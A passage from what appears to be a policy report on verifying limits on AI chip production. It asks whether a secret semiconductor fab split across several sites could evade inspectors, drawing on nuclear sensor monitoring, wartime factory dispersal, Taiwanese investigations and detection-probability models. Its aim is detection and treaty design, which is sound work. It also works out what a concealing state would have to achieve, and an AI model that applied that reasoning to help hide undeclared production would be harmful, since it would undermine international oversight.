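The sites have to exchange schedules, machine settings and measurements. Encryption hides the content of these messages but not necessarily their volume, timing or destination. Many businesses exchange data all day, so heavy traffic alone is weak evidence. A burst of data that regularly accompanied each shipment between the sites would be stronger evidence. Analysts would need access to the network to notice it, and they might not be able to observe any traffic if the sites used a private cable.

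These methods work best together because their errors have different causes. Vans may look like a food company's in photographs, for example, but a real food company would not order parts for etching machines.

### Measured evidence from Oak Ridge

Nuclear monitoring offers some measured evidence on a similar problem. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the US Department of Energy's MINOS project (Multi-Informatics for Nuclear Operations Scenarios) studies a research reactor and a neighbouring plant that processes radioactive material. Staff at the plant prepare pieces of material called targets, send them to the reactor for irradiation and later bring them back by road. Wafers would make a similar round trip to a separate lithography site.

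*Curation and Dissemination of Complex Multi-modal Data Sets for Radiation Detection* (2025) describes an effort to work out what a nuclear facility is doing by combining data from several kinds of sensor. Ghawaly describes six stations around two buildings, each with gamma-ray, neutron and weather sensors, video, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Other instruments record gases, ground vibration and sound too low for people to hear. According to *Integrating Seismic, Infrasound, and Radiation Data to Characterize Movements of Nuclear Materials*, movements matter because a facility has a normal rhythm of trips in each direction, and a change in that rhythm may indicate misuse.

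Simple radiation alarms performed poorly in one month of data from a single station. A test that compared the radiation count in successive minutes caught 22 of 23 known transfers but also flagged about 540 other minutes, or 18 a day. A looser setting caught all 23 but added 397 false alarms, while the strictest setting missed about 60 percent of the transfers. Rain caused some of the false alarms because it washes natural radioactive material out of the air.

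Even the 22 detections may overstate how well the test worked. If the records gave no exact time for a transfer, any alarm on the same day counted as a detection. With 18 false alarms a day, some of the 22 could be coincidences.

Dayman, Hite and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking Material Transfers at a Nuclear Facility with Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, reduced the false alarms in two steps, the first of which was to find a more specific sign of the material. The irradiated targets travel in a cask of steel, concrete and water, which blocks the gamma rays that would normally identify them. But neutrons from the targets still strike the cask and probably produce other gamma rays with unusually high energies. The researchers therefore measured each minute how far the radiation at each station had shifted towards higher energies, and a large departure from the recent median triggered an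 alarm.

Second, the researchers used the order of the alarms. A vehicle on a known route passes the stations in a certain sequence, while rain or an unrelated shipment usually produces a different pattern. The researchers trained a neural network to recognize transfers from 20 minutes of alarms at a time across all six stations. The site had recorded too few real transfers for training, so they used simulated trips with varying routes, speeds and start times.

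They then ran the system on all the data for May 2020, more than 2,200 periods of 20 minutes. It reported four transfers. One was a known transfer on 27 May. The researchers could not explain the other three, although the raw measurements showed that something unusual had happened. Four alarms in a month leave people very little to check, but they do not establish the system's accuracy. The three unexplained alarms could be real or false, and one confirmed transfer is too few to estimate how many the system would miss.

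Sensors that do not rely on radiation gave less precise results. Eight seismometers around the site recorded the ground shaking and low-frequency noise made by large vehicles. A researcher quoted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the resolution as "not great" but enough to hint at a vehicle's direction. Sensor position also matters. In *Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operations Using Spatial Importance and Multisensor Networks*, Tibbets (2022) developed ways to measure how much each sensor, or group of neighbouring sensors, helps a model recognise the reactor's operating state.

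Finding a split fab would be harder in most respects. Wafers give off no radiation, so the most specific sensors at Oak Ridge would be useless, and a van carrying them would shake the ground less than a truck carrying a heavy cask. The MINOS researchers also knew which two buildings to watch, which routes the vehicles took and when some of the transfers happened, while inspectors might know none of this.

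Inspectors looking for a separate lithography site would have one advantage over the MINOS researchers, which is that there would be more trips to observe. In the example, the site would need about 1,400 loaded trips a month, compared with 23 transfers in the month of Oak Ridge data. Inspectors could miss most of those trips and still recognise the pattern. A stage split would need only about ten trips a month, so inspectors would have less data than the MINOS researchers did.

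### Aircraft factories in wartime Germany

In February 1944 the German government ordered its aircraft industry to disperse, to protect factories from bombs rather than hide them from inspectors. It planned to move the work of 27 main plants into 729 small ones and had reached about 300 by the end of the Second World War. Engine makers spread from about 51 plants to 249 locations in five months. This account comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), which drew on plant visits, captured records and interviews with German officials.

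Aircraft production is relatively easy to divide because workers can build wings, tails and fuselage sections in different places and join them at the end. Companies usually did each kind of work in at least two places, so that one raid could not stop production. Some plants that made parts for the same aircraft were several hundred miles apart.

Dispersing production was expensive. The aircraft company Junkers spent about 50 million Reichsmarks on its own dispersal. One German estimate found that dispersed production needed 20 percent more workers, including people for transport, inspection and planning. There were too few experienced managers for all the sites, and design changes became very hard to carry out at so many locations.

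Factories also had trouble keeping their tools identical. They built aircraft parts in large frames called jigs, and sent master jigs from plant to plant to check that the parts would fit together. As transport deteriorated, they could not always send them. A chipmaker that divided a fab would also have to match machines at different sites, to much smaller tolerances.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Allied bombing kept Germany from building about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. It attributed roughly half of that loss, or 9,000 aircraft, to dispersing factories and the inefficient production that followed. This was about 13 percent of what Germany might otherwise have built. But the Survey judged that Germany would probably have lost at least as many if it had left the factories where they were.

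Dispersal made the German industry dependent on railways and roads, which were easy to bomb. By the end of 1944, assembly plants could not get engines and other parts, even though many of the factories that made them were still working. The investigators concluded that "dispersal defeated itself". Germany had already begun to concentrate production again, this time underground. Managers of an engine-parts plant in a gypsum mine decided that such a site had to be a nearly complete factory, with its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly line.

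However, dispersal hid production quite well. Allied intelligence on the industry had been reasonably good in 1943 and became worse once the plants moved. Official estimates put German aircraft production in 1944 at 22,440, but actual deliveries were 39,807. The Allies never found the exact location of any of the small wooden factories that Germany built in forests late in the war. One of them, at Horgau near Augsburg, employed 845 people.

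The forest factories used a nearby motorway as a runway for their finished jets. Allied analysts noticed this in aerial photographs, and fighters destroyed many aircraft parked along the road, but the Allies did not find the factories. Observers can therefore learn from a visible transport link that production is nearby without being able to locate it.

The comparison with chips holds best for management and transport, because any divided plant would need extra staff, make design changes more slowly and depend on deliveries. The comparison is weaker on cost, because Germany started with about twice the factory capacity it needed. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) explains that spare machinery throughout German industry made it fairly easy to replace what bombs destroyed. A state that struggles to import scanners would have no such reserve.

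Aircraft parts also differ from chips. Most travel towards final assembly and do not come back, so their production resembles a stage split far more than a split that requires 140 trips to a lithography site. A wing can also tolerate dust and delay. The wooden factory in the forest at Horgau had about 2,300 square metres of floor space, similar to the cleanroom at the example's wiring site, but it did not need 7 megawatts of power or a supply of ultrapure water.

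Allied intelligence in the Second World War is not a fair test of modern inspection. The Allies had aerial photographs, agents and prisoners, but no satellites, phone records or right to inspect sites. However, German production finally stopped because the Allies bombed the railways, and chip production under inspection would probably not be disrupted in this way.

### More staff and spare parts

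The German estimate of 20 percent would mean about 44 extra people at the example plant. The true number could easily be higher, because a fab runs around the clock. Staffing one guard post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people once leave is included, and so does keeping one technician always on duty.

If every site needs two guards and four technicians on duty at all times, each site needs about 30 people across all shifts, so three sites need 60 more than one. Putting lithography at a separate site would also require about 20 drivers. Some of the technicians would not be duplicates, since a site with no implanters needs nobody to repair them, but every wafer site needs technicians for its pumps, cleaning machines and measuring equipment.

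Extra staff also leave traces. They need recruitment, training and housing, and engineers with rare skills are likely to have former colleagues who know where they went. An engineer who regularly travels between two supposedly unrelated companies is stronger evidence of a link than a van making the same trip. Each additional employee might also talk to inspectors.

Stocking spare parts also becomes less efficient when production is split. If an average of four pumps fail at random in the time it takes to get replacements, a single plant needs eight spares to have a 98 percent chance of not running out. If the pumps are divided equally between two sites, each site needs five spares, or ten in all. Four sites would need three each, or twelve in all.

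Splitting production across several sites increases the total number of parts ordered, but by too little for a supplier to notice from the total alone. Delivery addresses are more useful. One company might order identical parts for several buildings supposedly used for different work, or several companies might share a maintenance contract, a bank account or a purchasing manager. Analysts can check company registers, customs records and suppliers' invoices for such links. But sales through distributors often obscure the final user, and a government can withhold its own records.

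### Concealed chip companies in Taiwan

Investigators in Taiwan have recently exposed hidden Chinese ownership of technology companies. Chinese companies need permission to operate there, and some have posed as local or foreign firms to hire chip engineers without it. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) summarises a September 2026 investigation by Kinling Lo for the news site Rest of World, *Taiwan’s six-year hunt for China’s undercover chip labs*. Rest of World reported that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau had completed 166 cases in six years against technology companies that allegedly hid links to China. It found court records for 36 of them, all of which ended in convictions.

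Taiwanese cases become public only after a judgment, so more than 36 of the 166 cases may have succeeded. The figures also leave out any companies that investigators never found. Some companies escaped prosecution for years. Prosecutors say a software operation linked to the founder of the phone maker OnePlus began in 2014 and recruited more than 70 engineers, but his arrest warrant became public only in November 2025.

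Companies usually disguised themselves on paper by registering as businesses from another country or naming a non-Chinese representative. Prosecutors said that Gongjin Electronics, a maker of networking equipment, first applied openly and was refused over alleged military ties. They said it then returned through a foreign investment structure with a Japanese representative, while its operating money still came from China. According to Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*, the authorities also accused SMIC of using a subsidiary that posed as a Samoan firm.

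Working relationships were harder to disguise than company papers. One engineer took a job in Hsinchu with a supposedly American company, Blue Ocean Smart System, at about twice the usual salary. He noticed that he never spoke to an American colleague. Everyone in his weekly meetings, including the people who received his chip designs, was in Nanjing, home of a Chinese firm with almost the same name. Investigators raided the office in August 2021 and it closed.

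Some dispute the authorities' account. VeriSilicon, a chip-design company whose Taiwanese subsidiary was raided in 2022, said the office only handled sales. Hui He, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, argues that Chinese companies were hiring abroad for ordinary commercial reasons, as Western companies do in China.

Prosecutors found it much easier to prove that a company lacked permission than that it had stolen technology. The Hsinchu office prosecutes about 70 percent of its cases of unauthorised operation but only about 20 percent of its trade-secret cases. An agreement that required every chip site to register could give inspectors the same advantage. They would need to show only that an unregistered site did chip work, not reconstruct the whole network or prove which chips it made.

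The searches still took a great deal of effort and legal power. The Investigation Bureau assigned all 2,000 of its investigators to the campaign when it began in 2020. In a single round in the summer of 2026, investigators searched 64 locations and interviewed 114 people, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent*.

Taiwan was investigating foreign companies on its own territory, where it could search offices and question staff. International inspectors would rarely have such powers, and in the case of an undeclared fab, the government that had them would be the one hiding the plant. The companies in Taiwan were also mostly design and research offices, and 33 of the 36 convictions involved such work. An office is easier to hide than a chip plant because it needs no scanners, gases or wafer deliveries, so investigators had to rely almost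 entirely on people, money and records to find these offices.

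## Whether a divided network is harder to find

Dividing a fab gives inspectors more sites to find but less to recognise at each one. If a network has k sites, and inspectors have the same independent chance p of finding each, their chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that inspectors would have a 50 percent chance of finding a single undeclared fab. If the owner splits it among five sites, each equally likely to be found and independent of the others, the chance that inspectors find at least one falls below 50 percent only if the chance of finding each site is below about 13 percent, roughly a quarter of the chance for the complete plant. At 15 percent per site, the chance of finding at least one is about 56 percent, and the owner would have done better to keep everything in one place.

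| Number of sites | Break-even p if a single fab has a 50% chance of discovery | Break-even p if a single fab has a 90% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 68% |
| 3 | 21% | 54% |
| 5 | 13% | 37% |
| 10 | 7% | 21% |

In practice, some sites would be easier to find than others. In a stage split, the transistor site still has most of the features of a complete fab. If inspectors had a 45 percent chance of finding it and a 20 percent chance of finding the wiring site, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.8, or 56 percent. The split would help the owner only if the chance of finding the wiring site were below about 9 percent.

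Nobody has measured these probabilities for chip plants, so the model shows what an owner would have to achieve but not whether that is possible.

### Noticing a site and recognising it

To find a site, inspectors have to notice it and then recognise what it is for. If n is the chance that they notice a site and r is the chance that they recognise one they have noticed, then the chance that they find it is p = n × r.

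Suppose inspectors have a 60 percent chance of noticing each of five partial sites, and a 20 percent chance of recognising a site for what it is once they notice it. Their chance of recognising each site is then 12 percent. They will notice three sites on average and almost certainly at least one, but they have only a 47 percent chance of recognising at least one. If better training or measurements raised the chance of recognising a noticed site to 30 percent, that 47 percent would rise to 63 percent.

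In 2023 the US Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei was building a secret collection of fabs across China to get around sanctions, with an estimated $30 billion in state funding, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Huawei is Building Secret Network for Chips, Trade Group Reportedly Warns*. The buildings were easy to see in satellite photographs, but it was hard to establish who controlled them and what they would make.

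Dividing a fab makes it harder to recognize because it separates clues that are much stronger evidence when found together. For example, a country might have 1,000 candidate sites, and there might be four clues that a site is a fab, such as scanner parts or etching gases. A complete fab shows all four, and each clue also appears at one in ten innocent factories. If the clues are independent, the expected number of innocent sites showing all four is only about 0.1, so a site that does is very probably a fab.

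Now suppose the fab is split between two sites, each of which shows two of the clues. For each half, about ten innocent sites will show the same two clues. Inspectors then have two lists of about 11 suspects, with one real site on each.

Looking for links between sites on the two lists would help. Only one of the 121 possible pairs is real. If vans run regularly between 1 percent of the innocent pairs, inspectors who check for van traffic can expect to be left with the real pair and about one false one. They could also visit all 11 sites on one of the lists, which would find half of the fab without having to connect it to the other half.

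Splitting production therefore hides much more from a verifier that has only satellites and purchase records than from one that can also visit a dozen or so sites. The real lists would probably be longer, because the clues are not independent. For example, a lawful sensor plant uses many of the same machines and gases as a fab.

### When discoveries are connected

The formula assumes that finding one site does not affect the chance of finding the others. In practice, one site can lead to the rest through vans, shared suppliers or staff who travel between them. With five independent sites and a p of 0.13, the chance of finding all five is about 4 in 100,000. If the first discovery exposed the whole network half the time, that chance would be about 25 percent.

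Inspectors may not need to find every site to stop production, because each wafer has to pass through all the stages. Closing the only lithography site stops production everywhere, at least until the owner replaces it. Finding the other sites still matters, because otherwise the owner could keep most of the machines and restart production once the lithography site is replaced.

Some connections help the owner instead. A single weakness in the verifier, such as having no informants or no access to records, could hide every site. Suppose p is the same at all five sites and is equally likely to be 0.25, because the verifier has good sources in the country, or 0.01, because it has none. The average is still 0.13, but the chance of finding at least one site falls from 50 percent to about 41 percent. Clues may also go to different agencies or governments that never compare them, so the two lists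 of suspects would stay separate.

### How slow production helps the verifier

An owner has to keep the network secret until it has made enough chips to matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) adds time to a model of secret nuclear programmes in this way:

R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) [1 − Pr(D_t)] dt

T is the period the model covers, λ(t) is the rate at which states start secret attempts, and Pr(D_t) is the chance of detecting one at time t. R is the expected number of attempts that escape detection, although the paper calls it a probability. If states make one attempt every ten years on average and inspectors detect 90 percent, R is 0.1 after ten years.

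The paper bases its detection rate on the International Atomic Energy Agency's target of about 90 percent for significant diversions of nuclear material. That target is a poor guide to the chance of finding an undeclared site. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the agency's earlier system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

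The useful measure for a chip plant is the chance that inspectors find it before it reaches a given output. Suppose the running example has a mature process with 0.1 killing defects per square centimetre. At a single site, it would make about 146,000 working chips a month and reach its millionth about ten months after the first wafer entered production. With all lithography at a separate site, the transport losses assumed earlier would halve the monthly output, and the millionth chip would take about 18 months.

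If inspectors had a 5 percent chance each month of finding either the single plant or the divided network, they would have a 40 percent chance of finding the single plant before it made its millionth chip and a 60 percent chance of finding the divided network before it did. To lower the network's risk to 40 percent, the owner would have to reduce the monthly chance of detection for the whole network to about 2.8 percent. Splitting production by stage instead gives inspectors almost no extra time.

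### What published work says about secret fabs

Most published judgements about secret fabs are brief, and few consider a fab divided among several sites. Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. One reason is that experts are scarce. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip production, and they propose checking that these people are not working on secret projects. Dividing a fab does not reduce the need for such experts and may increase it.

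In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. They expect the argument to weaken as dangerous AI requires less computing power, since a smaller fab would then be enough. Even so, they think hidden data centres would become impossible to find before hidden fabs did.

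Complexity seems a bigger obstacle to secret chip production than size. The running example needs about 24 megawatts and 7,500 square metres of cleanroom, which would not be unusual for an industrial site. The harder problem is obtaining about 250 suitable machines and making them work together.

In this example, needing fewer chips would also help the owner by reducing traffic between sites. If 10,000 working chips were enough, a plant with separate lithography would need only about 28 lots. Spread over a year, these lots would make about 11 trips between sites a day, compared with 930 at full production. The plant would still need at least one of every essential machine, so its equipment would shrink much less than its traffic.

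*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends watching for new fabs being built, controlling machines and materials, and inspecting known fabs. It also proposes using satellite images and electricity data to check that closed fabs stay closed. Splitting production across sites mainly weakens the search for new construction, because a site that does only part of the work may look like another kind of factory.

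*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips. The group describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, new chips would be easy to control because only a few factories can make them, and both countries would send auditors to those factories. The essay also reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

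These estimates concern chips that already exist, and the essay gives no separate figure for secret production. An undeclared fab could change the result because it would keep adding to the hidden stock. *How to Catch a GPU* counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and 1.5 percent of that is about 300,000. The single-site version of the example plant could make that many in about two months once it was running well. However, its chips might be much less powerful, and the world's stock will probably be far larger by the time any such agreement begins.

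### The sceptics' case

Sceptics of verification can point to the failure to stop chip smuggling into China, a country that many governments already watch closely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that smugglers have probably brought in enough AI chips to undermine US controls significantly. It adds that earlier smuggling of American technology rarely led to penalties.

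China's secret EUV project in Shenzhen is an even better example for sceptics, because EUV scanners are the machines verifiers most hope to track. According to the Reuters report reposted by SemiWiki, the project was part of a six-year government programme, and its engineers used parts from older ASML machines available on the second-hand market. The public knows about the project's prototype only because insiders spoke to Reuters.

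Sales records can also understate a known machine's capabilities. *China's secret EUV machine*, an industry newsletter, reports that Chinese fabs have improved older ASML scanners with second-hand lenses, sensors and wafer stages, the platforms that move the wafer under the light. Scanners made in China leave no foreign sales record.

The government hiding the fab would control the local police and records, and it could have acquired many of its machines legally before it signed the agreement. The known cases are also a biased sample because they exclude projects that stayed secret.

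Chip smuggling and the Shenzhen project are good reasons not to rely on export records alone, but they are weaker evidence that a divided fab could make chips in secret for years. Smuggled chips are small finished goods that need no cleanroom or technicians, and the Shenzhen project had built only a prototype. Neither case required an owner to keep hundreds of machines at several sites running together.

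### Tracking machines

Tracking machines works almost as well when an owner divides a fab, because the process still needs the same kinds of machine and often extra spares. Suppose each of the example's 250 machines independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the project through its purchase, delivery or repair. The chance that at least one does is then 92 percent, or 94 percent if division requires 25 more machines. Both figures are too high if one trusted supplier provides many of the machines, but the number of machines still matters more here than the number of buildings.

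Inspectors would need access to Chinese toolmakers as well as foreign ones.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set precedents for monitoring both imports and domestic production. Baker describes a procurement channel through which Iran had to seek approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. The International Atomic Energy Agency also monitored the places where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Similar rules for chips would require approval for imported chipmaking machines and monitoring of the factories that make such machines domestically.

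### Accounting for wafers at declared plants

A state could do some steps at declared fabs, which already have the machines, and hide only the rest at undeclared sites. Inspectors could look for this by comparing each plant's purchases, unfinished wafers and output.

Wafers are easier to account for than bulk materials because inspectors can count them. National totals would still be too coarse to reveal the diversion of 5,000 wafers a month in the example. If a country's fabs used a million wafers a month, that would be only 0.5 percent, which test wafers and scrap could easily conceal. Checks at each plant would be much stricter. If a fab that used 40,000 wafers a month could leave 1 percent unexplained, it could divert only 400, so the owner would need the help of 13 such fabs.

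Inspectors could also use Little's law to check the number of unfinished wafers in a declared fab. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month and takes 90 days to finish them should contain about 120,000 unfinished wafers. If 5,000 a month left halfway through for a secret wiring site, it would contain about 7,500 fewer, or 6 percent. The operator would also have to explain why those wafers never came out finished. If it said they were scrap, inspectors could ask to see them.

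Wafers that came in only for lithography would leave within hours and barely change the stock, so inspectors would have to check the scanners. The example's 5,000 wafers need 350,000 exposures a month. If the declared fab printed 40 layers on each of its own 40,000 wafers, it should make 1.6 million exposures a month. The secret work would add 22 percent to the exposures in the scanner logs and to the plant's photoresist use.

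Splitting production makes this kind of accounting more effective because half-made wafers have to move between sites, which doesn't happen when one secret fab does every step. Making many transfers also means using more wafers for the same output, about twice as many in the example with separate lithography. But accounting at declared plants reveals little about a network that uses none of them, except through the network's purchases of wafers and chemicals from declared suppliers.

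Some lawful companies also move unfinished wafers, as SK hynix appears to do between Wuxi and Icheon. An agreement could allow this if both sites reported each shipment and inspectors compared the sites' records.

Chipmakers would worry about revealing their processes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends neutral third-party authorities and data-sharing methods that protect trade secrets. The paper is mainly about preventing tampering with chips at known fabs, but inspectors could use the same arrangements to check wafer records. Inspectors could also stay at a fab permanently. US regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

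### Visiting suspect sites

Splitting production makes it harder for inspectors to choose which sites to visit, but some sites become harder to explain once inspectors arrive. A building with several scanners and no way to etch a wafer has few innocent uses. A box of half-finished wafers would be even stronger evidence, because inspectors could examine the patterns and ask where the earlier steps took place.

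Inspectors need to visit at short notice because an owner could remove wafers and records within hours, though not a 180-ton scanner. If they suspected several linked sites, they would do best to visit all of them at once, before staff at one could warn the others. This would take more inspectors than visiting a single fab.

Stronger inspection powers seem to help, judging by the nuclear record. After Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gave the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and better access to suspect sites. It also cut the notice for some inspections at declared facilities from 24 hours to two hours or less. Baker finds no known major failure under this system. But the evidence is limited because there were few known attempts at serious violations, and an undetected violation would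 not appear in the record.

A legal right to visit is not enough if governments hesitate to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country cannot legally refuse. Scher notes that no member has used this power. If governments saw each request as a serious accusation, they might wait for strong evidence before making one, and a divided fab is less likely to provide it. Frequent visits to sites that match a published list of building types or machines would be less accusatory.

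### Whistleblowers and a comparison with secret AI training

A divided fab employs more people who might expose it, and governments could encourage them to do so with money and protection. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and cites a US financial regulator that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The regulator has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

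*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies heavily on whistleblowers in a related case. MIRI has proposed an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its draft agreement would require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be registered. A violator might try to train a model on many groups below that threshold, in different places and connected over the internet.

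MIRI argues that a divided network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians would stay silent. Inspectors who examined one site might also find evidence that led them to the rest.

The argument about the number of people involved is much weaker for chips. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 10,000 people, a report within the year is almost certain. The example plant would have about 220 staff at a single site, or 270 with separate lithography, counting the extra guards, technicians and drivers. The chance of a report within five years would be 67 percent for the single site and 74 percent for the divided plant.

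The owner could cancel this difference by telling fewer people what the plant is for. If only half of the 270 knew enough to report it, the chance would fall to 49 percent. An employee who sees only etching machines may believe that the company makes sensors. Inspectors could publish the signs of a partial chip site, so that staff could report unusual machines or shipments without knowing the whole plan. The secrecy would also make it harder for the owner's engineers to trace faults.

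In other respects, a divided fab is more vulnerable than a training network. Training sites are interchangeable, so losing one barely affects the others, whereas a fab stops if it loses its only lithography site. Training sites can also exchange data over ordinary internet connections and disguise the traffic, but a divided fab has to ship wafers between its sites.

MIRI's solution to the training problem carries over to chip production. MIRI found that limiting computing power alone left a loophole, so it added a limit on the total memory of each group of chips. It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secret training and requires five times as many sites. A chip agreement would have a similar loophole if it required registration only of complete fabs, because the operator of a divided fab could claim that each site was exempt. The agreement could instead cover every site that does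 any lithography, etching, deposition or implantation on 300 mm wafers, whether or not it can finish a chip. An unregistered partial site would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors could act on it before finding the rest of the network.
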